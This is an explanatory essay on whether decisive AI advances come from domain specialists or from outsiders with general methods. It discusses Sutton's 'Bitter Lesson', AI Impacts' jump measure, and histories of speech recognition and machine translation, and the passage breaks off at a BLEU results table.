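# Do decisive AI advances come from domain specialists or from outsiders with general methods?

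## What counts as an insider, a general method and a jump

In speech recognition, chess, Go and protein structure prediction, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers improved their programs gradually for years or decades, until one system did far better than any before it. Veterans of the field built some of these systems, and newcomers built others using methods from elsewhere. Knowing which is more common would help forecasters guess where the next such advance will come from, and help governments and safety evaluators decide whom to watch.

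A *domain* is the problem area in which people judge a system, such as chess or protein structure. An *insider* is a person or organisation that had worked on the domain's problem for years before the advance. An *outsider* is new to the problem, however skilled elsewhere. These definitions are harder to apply than they look, and people describe the same advance both as the work of insiders and as the work of outsiders.

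AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* described its rise under the heading "Coming Out of Nowhere" and credited a team under Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy. The University of Alberta's *Deep minds master the game of go* credited David Silver and Aja Huang, who led the work and had both come from Alberta, where Martin Müller had more than 30 years of experience in computer-Go research. The university has an interest in claiming its graduates, but the two accounts are compatible because the first describes the laboratory and the second describes people who worked there.

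"Outsider" can also describe a method, or a system into which nobody has put much knowledge of the domain. Google's *AlphaGo*, the company's own announcement, stressed that the program used general machine learning and not hand-crafted rules, which makes AlphaGo sound like an outsider again, whoever wrote it. Four questions keep these senses apart:

1. Were the lead people insiders?
2. Was the organisation an insider?
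3. Was the method general, meaning that it works across many domains with little change?
4. How much *domain knowledge* did people build in, meaning facts and rules that they wrote into the system instead of letting it learn them?

The answers can come in almost any combination. A company new to a domain can hire its specialists, and a specialist with thirty years' experience can replace the hand-written rules with a trained neural network.

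### Search and learning

Two families of general method matter most. The first is *search*, in which a program tries out possibilities. In a board game, it lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, and its own answers to those, building a branching tree of future positions. It scores the positions at the tips of the tree, then works backwards to choose its current move, assuming each side picks its best option.

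The tree of possible moves quickly becomes too large to search in full. With b moves available at each turn, looking d turns ahead means examining b^d positions. If b is 30, that is 810,000 positions for four turns and about 656 billion for eight. Even IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million positions a second by Scientific American's account, would have needed almost an hour for the eight-turn search. Practical programs therefore skip most of the tree, either by proving that a branch cannot matter or by sampling the promising parts. The search procedure itself needs only the rules of the game, but people add domain knowledge if they write the scoring rules by hand.

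*Learning* with a neural network needs no such rules. A neural network is a large formula made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds them up and passes on a result. To recognise photographs, a network takes in pixel values and puts out a score for every possible label. Training begins with random weights. The training program feeds in a labelled example, measures the error E, and uses a procedure called backpropagation to work out how a small change in each weight w would change E. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error:

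w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Millions of repetitions later, the network labels photographs it has never met before. Where nobody can supply right answers, a network can learn from a score instead, a technique called reinforcement learning. DeepMind had used it before AlphaGo on 49 Atari video games, with only the screen and the points as input.

Both families can perform better with more *compute*, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Researchers often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute allows a deeper search, or a larger network trained on more examples.

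### Sutton's argument

The best-known argument for general methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin.

Sutton's argument starts from the fact that the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. A research project lasts only a few years, during which the available computing power is roughly fixed, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add human knowledge of the domain. Sutton grants that this always helps in the short term and that researchers find it satisfying. But hand-built knowledge complicates a program and makes it less able to use extra compute, and building it takes time away from work on search or learning. Progress levels off while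 computation keeps getting cheaper, until someone who has been scaling up search or learning overtakes the knowledge-based programs. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* compares methods and does not address who the winners are. A researcher with twenty years in computer chess can choose massive search as freely as a newcomer can. Sutton's own career illustrates this. According to Amii, Alberta's AI institute, he and Müller jointly supervised David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo.

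Sutton's argument supports a prediction about outsiders only if we add the premise that people with long experience of a domain are attached to its hand-built knowledge and will not give it up in time. Sutton hints at this when he mentions "psychological commitments" to one approach or the other. The premise may well be true, but it is a claim about researchers' habits, and the falling price of computers is not evidence for it.

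### Knowledge that helps, and knowledge that moves

The claim about methods also has critics. Michael Nielsen, writing as "an interested non-expert outsider", collected several objections in some quick notes on the essay. The sharpest came from people who use machine learning in physics. Kyle Cranmer, a particle physicist, pointed to problems in lattice field theory, where physicists calculate the behaviour of particles on a grid. Ordinary deep learning (training networks with many layers) is nearly hopeless on some of these problems, but works once designers build in the symmetries of the physics. A symmetry is a change that does not affect the answer. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and a network with that fact built in does not have to learn it from thousands of rotated copies. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed and named protein folding as another field that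 had moved fast by combining domain knowledge with learning. He suggested that Sutton's lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

Sutton could answer that mixtures of knowledge and computation may win for a while, but general methods win ultimately. Nielsen replies that "ultimately" offers no guidance, since it could mean five years or a hundred. That seems right. If the thesis has no date, no victory by a knowledge-heavy system can count against it, because its defenders can always say that general methods will win later. It is also almost no help in predicting what the next winning system will look like. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a self-taught chess program would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

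The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson*, written a week after Sutton's essay, that people still put human knowledge into the system, but in different places, when they design the network, choose the training procedure and label the data. His main example was the convolutional neural network, then the standard design for labelling images. It slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so it can recognise a cat in the corner as readily as one in the middle. Its designers built in the assumption that a cat can appear anywhere, so the network did not have to learn it.

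AlexNet, the most famous of these networks, partly supports Brooks. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and it won easily. In the 2017 reprint of their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they argue, much as Sutton does, that a general learning procedure with enough data and computation beats a programmer who understands the domain. But they also write that a model for this task needs "lots of prior knowledge". Theirs assumed, among other things, that nearby pixels depend on one another and that the statistics of an image are much the same all over it. They also trained the network on shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs, because an object stays the same object in a different light. All this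 is domain knowledge, but much less than went into the methods of rival teams, several of which relied on SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing small patches of an image.

Sutton's essay allows for convolution and "certain kinds of invariances", so he and Brooks disagree partly about how much knowledge is too much. For the question of insiders, it also matters whether only a specialist can supply that knowledge.

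The Toronto team is hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. Most vision researchers then believed that a vision system needed careful design by hand, and Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the field's leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and collaborators because a neural network gave no insight into how to design such a system. Toronto had not entered either of the two earlier ImageNet contests, while the runner-up, a laboratory at the University of Tokyo, had entered both. But Hinton had spent decades on neural networks, and for much of that time researchers had been testing them on images such as handwritten digits. The three were outsiders to the computer vision profession more than to the problem it studied. They also depended on vision researchers, who had built the ImageNet dataset. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost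 everyone by surprise*, AlexNet would have failed without it.

Brooks also worried that only very large companies could pay for the computation this style of research needs. An organisation may then make an advance because it is rich, whether or not it knows the domain. AlexNet did not depend on that kind of wealth, since it trained in five to six days on two graphics processors, chips developed for video games.

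### Measuring a jump

A *jump* is an advance far above what the domain's own past rate of progress would have predicted. AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological history for clues about the future of AI, has turned this into a number. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in years:

jump = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly progress − years since the old record

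Suppose the record stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800. At the earlier rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years. They took five, so the jump is 95 years. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example from suspension bridges. Between 1826 and 1929 the longest span grew by an average of 3.8 metres a year, and in 1931 the George Washington Bridge added more than 500 metres, or over 130 years of growth at that rate.

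AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that, because elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stands still for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has not jumped. The group records jumps of more than ten years, calls those of a hundred years or more "large", and calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judges it a clear break with an established trend. When the record is noisy or sparse, the trend is so uncertain that a new point far from it should not be very surprising.

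AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump of over ten years, and ten events produced robust jumps of more than a century. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists the ten, which include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons. None is an AI system, and neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings and ImageNet, contained a jump of even ten years. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 20 out of 38 is at best a loose upper bound on the base rate for similar trends. Two trends are also too few to show that AI progresses more smoothly than other fields.

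Many people date the rise of deep learning from AlexNet's result in the 2012 ImageNet contest. The contest scored programs by *top-5 error*, the share of test images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2014) reports a best error of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet reached 16.4%, and the runner-up 26.2%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless estimates that the jump equaled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on the scale used to measure error.

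| Scale | Progress 2010–2011 | Progress 2011–2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

AI Impacts finds the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate more plausible measures than the error rate itself, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% should be easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. This choice of measure doubles the size of the jump.

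AI Impacts is right that AlexNet was not a ten-year jump on the plain error rate, but no program could have made one. At 2.4 points a year, such a jump required a gain of 26.4 points within the year, and only 25.8 points of error remained.

The short baseline is as serious a problem. There were only two earlier contests, so the estimate of normal progress depends on a single year's gain. If the 2011 winner had improved by 0.7 points instead of 2.4, AlexNet would count as a jump of about 15 years on plain error rate. It is also unclear whether the field was still gaining 2.4 points a year by 2012, since the best entry other than AlexNet did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

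Progress sped up after AlexNet. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human at about 5%. From AlexNet's score, the error rate fell by roughly 40% a year, compared with less than 9% from 2010 to 2011. Grace noticed a similar pattern across the whole collection: 15 of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that somebody should check. If it holds, a jump is a warning that more fast progress will follow.

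Domain specialists made some of that later progress. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep convolutional networks, and almost all did in 2014. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group had come third in 2012 with hand-designed image features and an error of 27.0%. By 2014 its error was 7.3%, just behind the winner's.

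## Speech recognition: information theorists in the 1970s, neural networks around 2010

Speech recognition researchers have changed their main method twice. In the 1970s a few of them replaced hand-written rules about sounds and grammar with statistical models, and most of the field eventually followed. Around 2010 researchers began to put deep neural networks inside those models. Sutton uses speech recognition as an example of computation beating human knowledge, and on the whole it is one. It is harder to credit either specialists or outsiders, because newcomers had a large part in the first change and worked with veterans on the second.

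### The ARPA speech programme

From 1971 to 1976 the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) funded the Speech Understanding Research programme. The goal was a machine that could follow connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. The teams could choose a narrow subject and a highly artificial grammar. A sentence counted as understood if the machine identified the right request, even if it got a word wrong.

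Most teams tried to combine many kinds of expertise. Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, had separate modules for syllables, words, grammar and meaning. Each module read the current guesses from a shared "blackboard" and added its own, so a phonetician could write one module without knowing how the others worked. Jelinek writes in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that the programme also hired linguists as consultants, including the phonetician Peter Ladefoged.

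Bruce Lowerre, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, built Harpy, which used much of the same knowledge in a different way. A program first built a single network of 15,000 points from the grammar, the pronunciations of each word and rules about how neighbouring words run together. Every route through the network was a permitted sentence. Harpy then worked through the recording from start to finish, keeping only the routes that matched best so far.

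| System | Builder | Sentences misunderstood | Branching factor | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Carnegie Mellon | 5% | 33 | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | Carnegie Mellon | 9% and 26% | 33 and 46 | 85 |
| HWIM | Bolt Beranek and Newman | 56% | 196 | 500 |
| SDC | System Development Corporation | 76% | 105 | 92 |

The branching factor is the average number of words that the grammar allows next. A higher one makes recognition harder, so the error rates in the table are not all comparable. But Harpy and Hearsay-II were run on the same test, and Harpy was more accurate and faster. It could consider more possibilities during the search and had better rules for the joins between words, and Lowerre had more chance to tune it.

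Harpy, the winner of this contest, was a search program full of hand-written knowledge. It drew on the statistical approach but used the least computing of the four. Sutton's essay is therefore not quite right to credit the win to statistical methods that used hidden Markov models and much more computation. *The Harpy speech recognition system* explains that Harpy came out of a study of two earlier Carnegie Mellon programs, Hearsay-1 and Dragon. Dragon was a hidden Markov system by another graduate student, James Baker, and his wife Janet. Harpy kept a network like Dragon's but left out the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

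Jelinek calls Dragon "clearly the best" recogniser of the programme, but it was not among the four systems in the final comparison. Jelinek is also hardly neutral, since he had chosen the same method at IBM and later persuaded the company to hire both Bakers.

### How a hidden Markov model works

A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of an imaginary machine that moves between states. At each step the machine emits a sound, then either stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. The states are "hidden" because a listener hears only the sounds.

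Suppose a recogniser has to choose between "say" and "ace", which contain the same two speech sounds in opposite orders. It can detect only a hiss or a hum in each slice of the recording.

| State | Emits hiss | Emits hum | Stays | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| AY | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The recording is hiss, hiss, hum. For "say", the machine must start in S and finish by leaving AY, so it could have produced the recording in two ways:

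S, S, AY: 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0415

S, AY, AY: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0060

Together these give 0.0475. The same calculation for "ace", starting in AY, gives 0.0013. The sounds therefore favour "say" by 36 to 1.

That does not settle the matter, because some words are likelier than others to begin with. With A for the sounds and W for a string of words, the recogniser looks for the W that maximises

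P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor, the *acoustic model*, is the calculation above. The second, the *language model*, is the probability that a speaker would say those words. After "she served an", the word "ace" may be thousands of times as likely as "say", so the recognizer chooses "ace" even though the sounds fit "say" better.

The system learns these probabilities from data, so nobody has to write them by hand. A training procedure adjusts the acoustic model until it gives a high probability to recordings whose words are already known. *Hidden Markov model* credits the mathematics to L. E. Baum and coworkers, and none of that mathematics is specific to speech. For the language model, Jelinek's group counted how often each word followed the previous two in a large body of text. Many valid three-word sequences never appeared in that text. A probability of zero would have made them impossible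 to recognise, so the group blended in the counts for pairs and single words.

The program still used some domain knowledge. Its pronouncing dictionary listed the speech sounds in each word. The group also knew that neighbouring sounds affect one another, so it gave each sound a separate model for every pair of neighbours. With about 50 sounds, this meant 50³, or 125,000, models. That was far too many to train, so a statistical procedure merged similar ones.

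### The people at IBM

Frederick Jelinek trained at MIT in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages through unreliable channels. The formula above comes from that field. The speaker's words are the message, the recording is what arrives, and the recogniser has to recover the original words. Jelinek writes that it was "no wonder" the group thought of this model at once, since he and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written theses in information theory.

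Jelinek came to speech recognition almost by accident. He had forgotten to arrange work for the summer of 1972, so he telephoned a former colleague at IBM and learned that the company was starting a speech group. Within weeks he was running it. IBM started the group because it feared that computers would become powerful enough to satisfy everyone, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. Jelinek says only four of the group's early members knew anything about speech. Robert Mercer, whom he calls "a gift from heaven", was a newly graduated physicist.

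The group did have some experience with the problem, however. Three of those four members came from a small IBM speech team in North Carolina, and the company had demonstrated a spoken-digit recogniser at the 1964 World's Fair. Jelinek had wanted to become a linguist after sitting in on Noam Chomsky's lectures, until his thesis adviser objected.

James Baker is a different case, a mathematically trained newcomer who learned the domain while changing it. The University of Central Florida's *James Baker* lists his 1975 Carnegie Mellon doctorate as computer science and mathematics, but his thesis was on speech recognition. *James K. Baker*, on the engineering-history site ETHW, credits him with introducing hidden Markov models to the field. He and Janet Baker founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and in 1997 released the first general-purpose program for continuous dictation.

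Jelinek is now most famous for boasting that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. The evidence for that wording is poor. Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek* lists rival versions from a 1985 workshop and from 1988. The 1988 version, which a standard textbook gives as Jelinek's own recollection, is "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". The published proceedings do not contain it. Cox (2010), in *Outsiders' views of the value of linguistics*, notes that Jelinek's slides for a 2004 lecture appear to trace the remark to a 1988 talk. According to the blogger hal (2010), in *Very sad news*, Jelinek more or less denied in his 2009 award speech that this had happened. The printed speech does not mention the joke, but it says that IBM had lent the group three linguists, who returned to their own department at about the time the Bakers arrived. Jelinek probably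 said something of the kind, but there is no sign that he fired anyone.

The group did not dismiss grammar either. Its members were "sure" that a grammatical language model would beat counting triples of words, and in 1987 they commissioned a large collection of sentences with the grammar marked. They had also hoped that parts of speech would help to predict the next word, but they did not. Such results hardened the statistician's view. Ney (2009), in *Statistical Methods*, a set of slides from RWTH Aachen University, concluded from thirty years of speech recognition that phonetics and linguistics had contributed little.

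No one can say how large a jump IBM made, because the company attended ARPA's meetings but did not compete, and the two sides disagreed even about how to measure the difficulty of a task. Jelinek thought the branching factor misleading and instead used *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the recogniser must choose between. He put the perplexity of IBM's first task at about 7 and that of ARPA's at 2. By 1984 his group had a system that took dictation in close to real time with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, if it had trained on the speaker's voice and the speaker paused after every word. The group taught its methods in courses in Italy, the United States and Austria, and later used the same formula for translation.

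### Neural networks, the second time

In 2009 the standard recogniser was still a hidden Markov model. For each state, a mixture of Gaussians (several bell curves added together) described the sounds that the state was likely to emit. Speech researchers had already tried using neural networks instead of the Gaussians, and in 1993 Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan published a book on combining neural networks with hidden Markov models. But *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that those networks had a single hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output). Neither the hardware nor the training methods of the time could handle many layers and a lot of data, and the networks' gains were too small to displace the Gaussians.

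Geoffrey Hinton's students at Toronto, Abdel-rahman Mohamed and George Dahl, tried again with more layers. They used TIMIT, a *benchmark* (a fixed public test for comparing systems) that measures how well programs recognize individual speech sounds in sentences read aloud. Their network received 11 consecutive slices of sound and estimated which of 183 states the middle slice belonged to. They first trained it one layer at a time to model patterns in the recordings without using labels, a step called pretraining, and then used backpropagation on labelled speech. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton reported an error rate of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier method.

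By AI Impacts' formula, the Toronto group's result was not a jump. In the group's own list of earlier results, the lowest error rate fell from 26.1% in 1994 to 24.4% in 1998, or 0.43 points a year. At that rate, the group's 1.4-point improvement equals just over three years of progress, but it came eleven years after the 1998 result. An IBM team achieved a similar improvement on TIMIT at about the same time using established techniques.

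Two Microsoft researchers nevertheless took notice. Li Deng had been publishing on speech for some twenty years, and Dong Yu had been at the company since 1998. Their rival system, the hidden trajectory model, built in knowledge of how the vocal tract moves from sound to sound and had scored 24.8% on TIMIT. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013), in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition*, say that Microsoft compared the two systems' mistakes, found them very different, and took this as a reason to study the networks further.

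Dahl then worked with Yu, Deng and their colleague Alex Acero on recordings from Bing's mobile voice search, full of music, accents and background talk. The share of sentences with an error fell from 36.2% to 30.4%. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Yu, all from Microsoft, achieved the largest gain on Switchboard, a benchmark of telephone conversations.

| Task | What counts as an error | Gaussians | Deep network |
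|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search | Sentence | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Switchboard, test set 1 | Word | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| Switchboard, test set 2 | Word | 23.6% | 16.1% |
| Google Voice Input | Word | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| English broadcast news | Word | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| YouTube | Word | 52.3% | 47.6% |

Yu, Deng and Seide (2012), in *Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition Using Deep Tensor Neural Networks*, report that errors on Switchboard fell by over a third. The figures in the table show a reduction of slightly under a third, which is still very large for a mature benchmark. On test set 1, a Gaussian system needed nearly seven times as much training data, and several passes over each recording, to match the neural network. Gains were smaller elsewhere, and on broadcast news errors fell by only 7%.

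### What the networks kept

The new recognisers kept most of the old system, including the hidden Markov model, the language model and the search for the best string of words. Neural networks replaced only the Gaussians. The old system also labelled each slice of the training recordings with a state, and the network learned to predict those labels. On the Bing task, networks were more accurate when the labels came from a more accurate old system.

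Speech researchers had also worked out what the network should predict. On TIMIT its targets were simple speech sounds. On Bing and Switchboard they were sounds in the context of their neighbours, the kind of unit that IBM had pioneered, and Hinton and colleagues call this choice "crucial" to the Bing result. The connection between the two parts came from Bourlard and Morgan. A network estimates the probability of a state given the sound, whereas a hidden Markov model needs the probability of the sound given the state. Dividing by how common each state is turns one into the other, up to a factor that is the same for every state:

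P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) ÷ P(state)

The networks did make some domain knowledge unnecessary. Engineers had long processed the sound heavily because Gaussians work badly when the input numbers are correlated. Networks don't have this problem, and giving them less processed input cut the best error rate on TIMIT from 22.4% to 20.7%.

### Was it the people or the computers?

If Bourlard and Morgan had much of the idea in 1993, the second change may have needed only faster machines. Deng and colleagues attribute a good share of it to faster hardware, but they also credit more layers, sensible starting weights and the larger set of context-dependent targets. Graphics processors made training ten to a hundred times faster. Pretraining, the most distinctive part of the Toronto method, proved unnecessary when researchers had plenty of labelled speech and chose the scale of the random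 starting weights carefully. On Switchboard it improved results by less than one percentage point.

One Switchboard experiment helps separate the effect of depth from that of computing power. With 2011 hardware and over 300 hours of speech, a network with a single hidden layer got 29.4% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for the Gaussian model. Adding neighbouring slices of sound to the network's input lowered its error rate to 25.7%. A network with seven hidden layers and about the same number of weights reached 19.6%. Better labels and a final pruning of small weights accounted for the rest of the gain. More computing power would not have closed the gap for the shallow network, at least at this size, but nobody could have trained the deep one on this much speech in 1993.

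Computing power explains when the advance came better than it explains who made it. Microsoft and IBM could buy graphics processors as easily as Toronto could, and they had far more speech data. Toronto probably went first because its researchers still believed in neural networks when most speech researchers had lost interest. Without the Toronto researchers, a speech group would likely have tried the same thing within a few years, though this can't be tested.

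The episode also counts against the idea that specialists cling to their hand-built knowledge. Deng and Yu had spent years on a model of the vocal tract, yet they were among the first to adopt its competitor. The change was much easier to accept because they could replace one component of the recogniser and keep the rest.

### Whisper and after

Speech recognisers have since largely dropped the hidden Markov models and pronouncing dictionaries that survived in 2012. Whisper, released in 2022 by OpenAI, a company known for general language models, uses neither. It is a single neural network, trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, that turns sound directly into words. Almost the only speech knowledge left in its design is the division of the input into frequency bands that suit human hearing. Whisper did not beat the specialised systems on LibriSpeech, a benchmark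 of audiobook readings that they had been trained for, but OpenAI found that it made about half as many errors as they did on a varied set of other recordings.

Specialists stayed in the field despite this. In July 2025, Canary-Qwen, from the chip company NVIDIA, led Hugging Face's public ranking of English speech recognisers. It combines a network that NVIDIA's speech researchers had developed with a general language model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

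### The four questions

Mohamed had worked in speech groups in Egypt and Belgium before he reached Toronto in 2008. He is the person most likely to be misclassified as a machine-learning outsider, because he was Hinton's student and first author of the TIMIT paper. Hinton had also worked on neural networks for speech sounds in the 1980s.

| Question | Hidden Markov models, 1970s | Deep networks, 2009–2012 |
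|---|---|---|
| Were the lead people insiders? | Jelinek was not. Baker was a newcomer who wrote his thesis on speech. | Deng, Yu and Mohamed were. Dahl was not. Hinton was mainly a neural-network researcher. |
| Was the organisation an insider? | IBM only slightly. Carnegie Mellon became a centre of speech research during the ARPA programme. | Toronto's group was not. Microsoft was. |
| Was the method general? | Yes | Yes |
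| How much domain knowledge did people build in? | A moderate amount: speech sounds, their contexts and a pronouncing dictionary | Nearly as much, with less processing of the sound |

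## Machine translation: from linguists' rules to statistics to neural networks

The first large statistical translation system came from IBM's speech researchers. In the late 1980s, Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and several other colleagues of Jelinek applied the formula they used for recognising speech to translation between French and English. Until then, machine translation had mostly been the work of people who wrote rules.

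The best-known rule-based program was Systran. Peter Toma had developed it after working on Georgetown University's translation project, and the US Air Force and the European Commission used it. To translate *pluie forte*, a program of this kind looks up *pluie*, a noun meaning "rain", and *forte*, an adjective meaning "strong". A rule then moves the adjective in front of the noun, which gives "strong rain", so somebody has to add an entry that translates *forte* as "heavy" when it describes rain. Systran's staff had been adding such entries since the late 1960s, and any new one could interfere with the old ones.

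### Candide

IBM's program, Candide, learned from examples instead. Its designers pretended that every French sentence F had started out as an English sentence E and had been garbled on the way. To translate F, the program looks for the E that maximises

P(E) × P(F | E)

This is the speech formula with French words in place of sounds. P(E) is again the language model, and P(F | E), the translation model, is the probability that this English would turn into that French. Although we already have the French, calculating its probability lets the translation model be quite crude, because the language model rules out bad English.

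In IBM's simplest translation model, each French word comes from one of the English words, all equally likely beforehand, and word order does not matter. Suppose "rain" produces *pluie* with probability 0.9, "strong" produces *forte* with probability 0.5, and "heavy" produces *forte* with probability only 0.1. The probability of getting *pluie forte* from "heavy rain" is then (½ × 0.9) × (½ × 0.1) = 0.0225. With invented figures for the language model, three candidates compare as follows:

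| English | Language model (per 100 million) | Translation model | Product (per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy rain | 80 | 0.0225 | 1.8 |
| strong rain | 2 | 0.1125 | 0.225 |
| rain heavy | 1 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |

The translation model favours "strong" by five to one, but "heavy rain" is forty times as common in English as "strong rain", so the combined odds favour "heavy rain" by eight to one. The language model also puts the adjective in the right place without a rule.

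The program learned its word probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, about 1.8 million pairs of sentences in English and French. Nobody had marked which word translated which. In a simplified example, the only pairs are *la pluie* / "the rain" and *la neige* / "the snow". The program starts by assuming that each English word is equally likely to produce any of the three French words, so it credits half of each French word to each English word in the same pair. "The" receives half of *la* from each pair, but only half of *pluie* and half of *neige* in total, so its probability of producing *la* rises from 1/3 to 1/2. On the second pass, "rain" receives two-thirds of *pluie* because it is now twice as likely as "the" to produce that word. Repeating this gradually matches the right words. IBM called the links between them *alignments*.

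### Candide against Systran

ARPA funded Candide and two other research systems and tested them alongside commercial programs. White, O'Connell and Carlson (1993), in *Evaluation of Machine Translation*, note that the systems in ARPA's programme differed radically in their languages, theory and intended use, so most comparisons between them mean little. But Candide and Systran both translated French into English. Judges rated fluency (how well the English read) and adequacy (how much of the meaning came through) from 0 to 1. ARPA's evaluators changed their methods in 1993 and rescored the 1992 translations with the new methods.

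| System | Fluency, 1992 | Fluency, 1993 | Adequacy, 1992 | Adequacy, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| Systran | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |

Candide's English read better, but Systran conveyed more of the meaning. Candide's newcomers had done remarkably well after five years against a program with more than two decades of work behind it, but they had not beaten it, and the result was certainly not a sudden advance.

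Many translation researchers were hostile to the statistical method. An anonymous reviewer of the group's 1988 conference paper wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". Pierre Isabelle, who heard Brown present the method that year, later remembered the audience shaking their heads and grunting in disbelief. Yorick Wilks, a veteran of rule-based language processing, made a more serious objection. He compared Candide to the folk tale of stone soup, in which a traveller boils a stone and then persuades the villagers to add vegetables. Wilks expected the statisticians to need linguistics before long. They did add some, and by 1994 Candide had a language model that used a formal grammar.

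Brown and Mercer left for a hedge fund in 1993, and specialists carried the method on. Kevin Knight, who had worked on one of Candide's rule-based rivals in the ARPA programme, helped spread it through a 1999 workshop that rebuilt IBM's models as free software. Hermann Ney had also come from speech recognition. In Germany's Verbmobil project, which translated spoken dialogue, judges rejected 29% of the sentences from his statistical system and 51% of those from the next best approach. Researchers then moved from single words to *phrase-based* translation, which learns to translate short strings of words as units. In 2007 Google replaced Systran with its own statistical system for most languages.

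### How BLEU works

Statistical researchers needed to test small changes every day, and human judges were too slow. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, which counts how many of a translation's words and word sequences also appear in a human translation:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the program's translation that match the human version, p₂ is the share of two-word sequences that match, and so on up to p₄. Each word or sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the human version, so a program cannot raise its score by repeating a word. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100.

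Suppose the human wrote "heavy rain fell all night" and the program wrote "heavy rain fell during the night". The program's version matches the human's on four of its six words, two of its five word pairs, one of its four three-word sequences and none of its three four-word sequences, so a good translation scores zero. Pooling the counts over thousands of sentences makes BLEU much more sensible, but it still measures resemblance to one person's wording.

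### Neural translation, 2013 to 2016

Phil Blunsom of Oxford had spent years on statistical translation when he and his student Nal Kalchbrenner published a neural translation model in 2013. One network turned the source sentence into a list of numbers, and a second network used those numbers to predict the translation word by word. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom used the model only to re-rank candidate translations from another system, and at that task it roughly matched the best methods of the time.

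The next steps came mainly from outsiders. Ilya Sutskever, by then at Google, was one of AlexNet's three authors, and his co-authors on the translation work, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, were also neural-network researchers. Kyunghyun Cho had just finished a doctorate on neural networks when he joined Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, where Dzmitry Bahdanau was a student intern. However, two translation researchers from Le Mans co-wrote Cho's 2014 paper.

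All three groups reported English–French results on the same 2014 test:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Standard phrase-based system | 33.3 |
| The same, with Cho's network helping to score phrases | 33.9 |
| Bahdanau's network alone | 28.5 |
| Five of Sutskever's networks together | 34.8 |
| Sutskever's networks re-ranking the phrase-based system's output | 36.5 |
| Best phrase-based entry in that year's contest | 37.0 |

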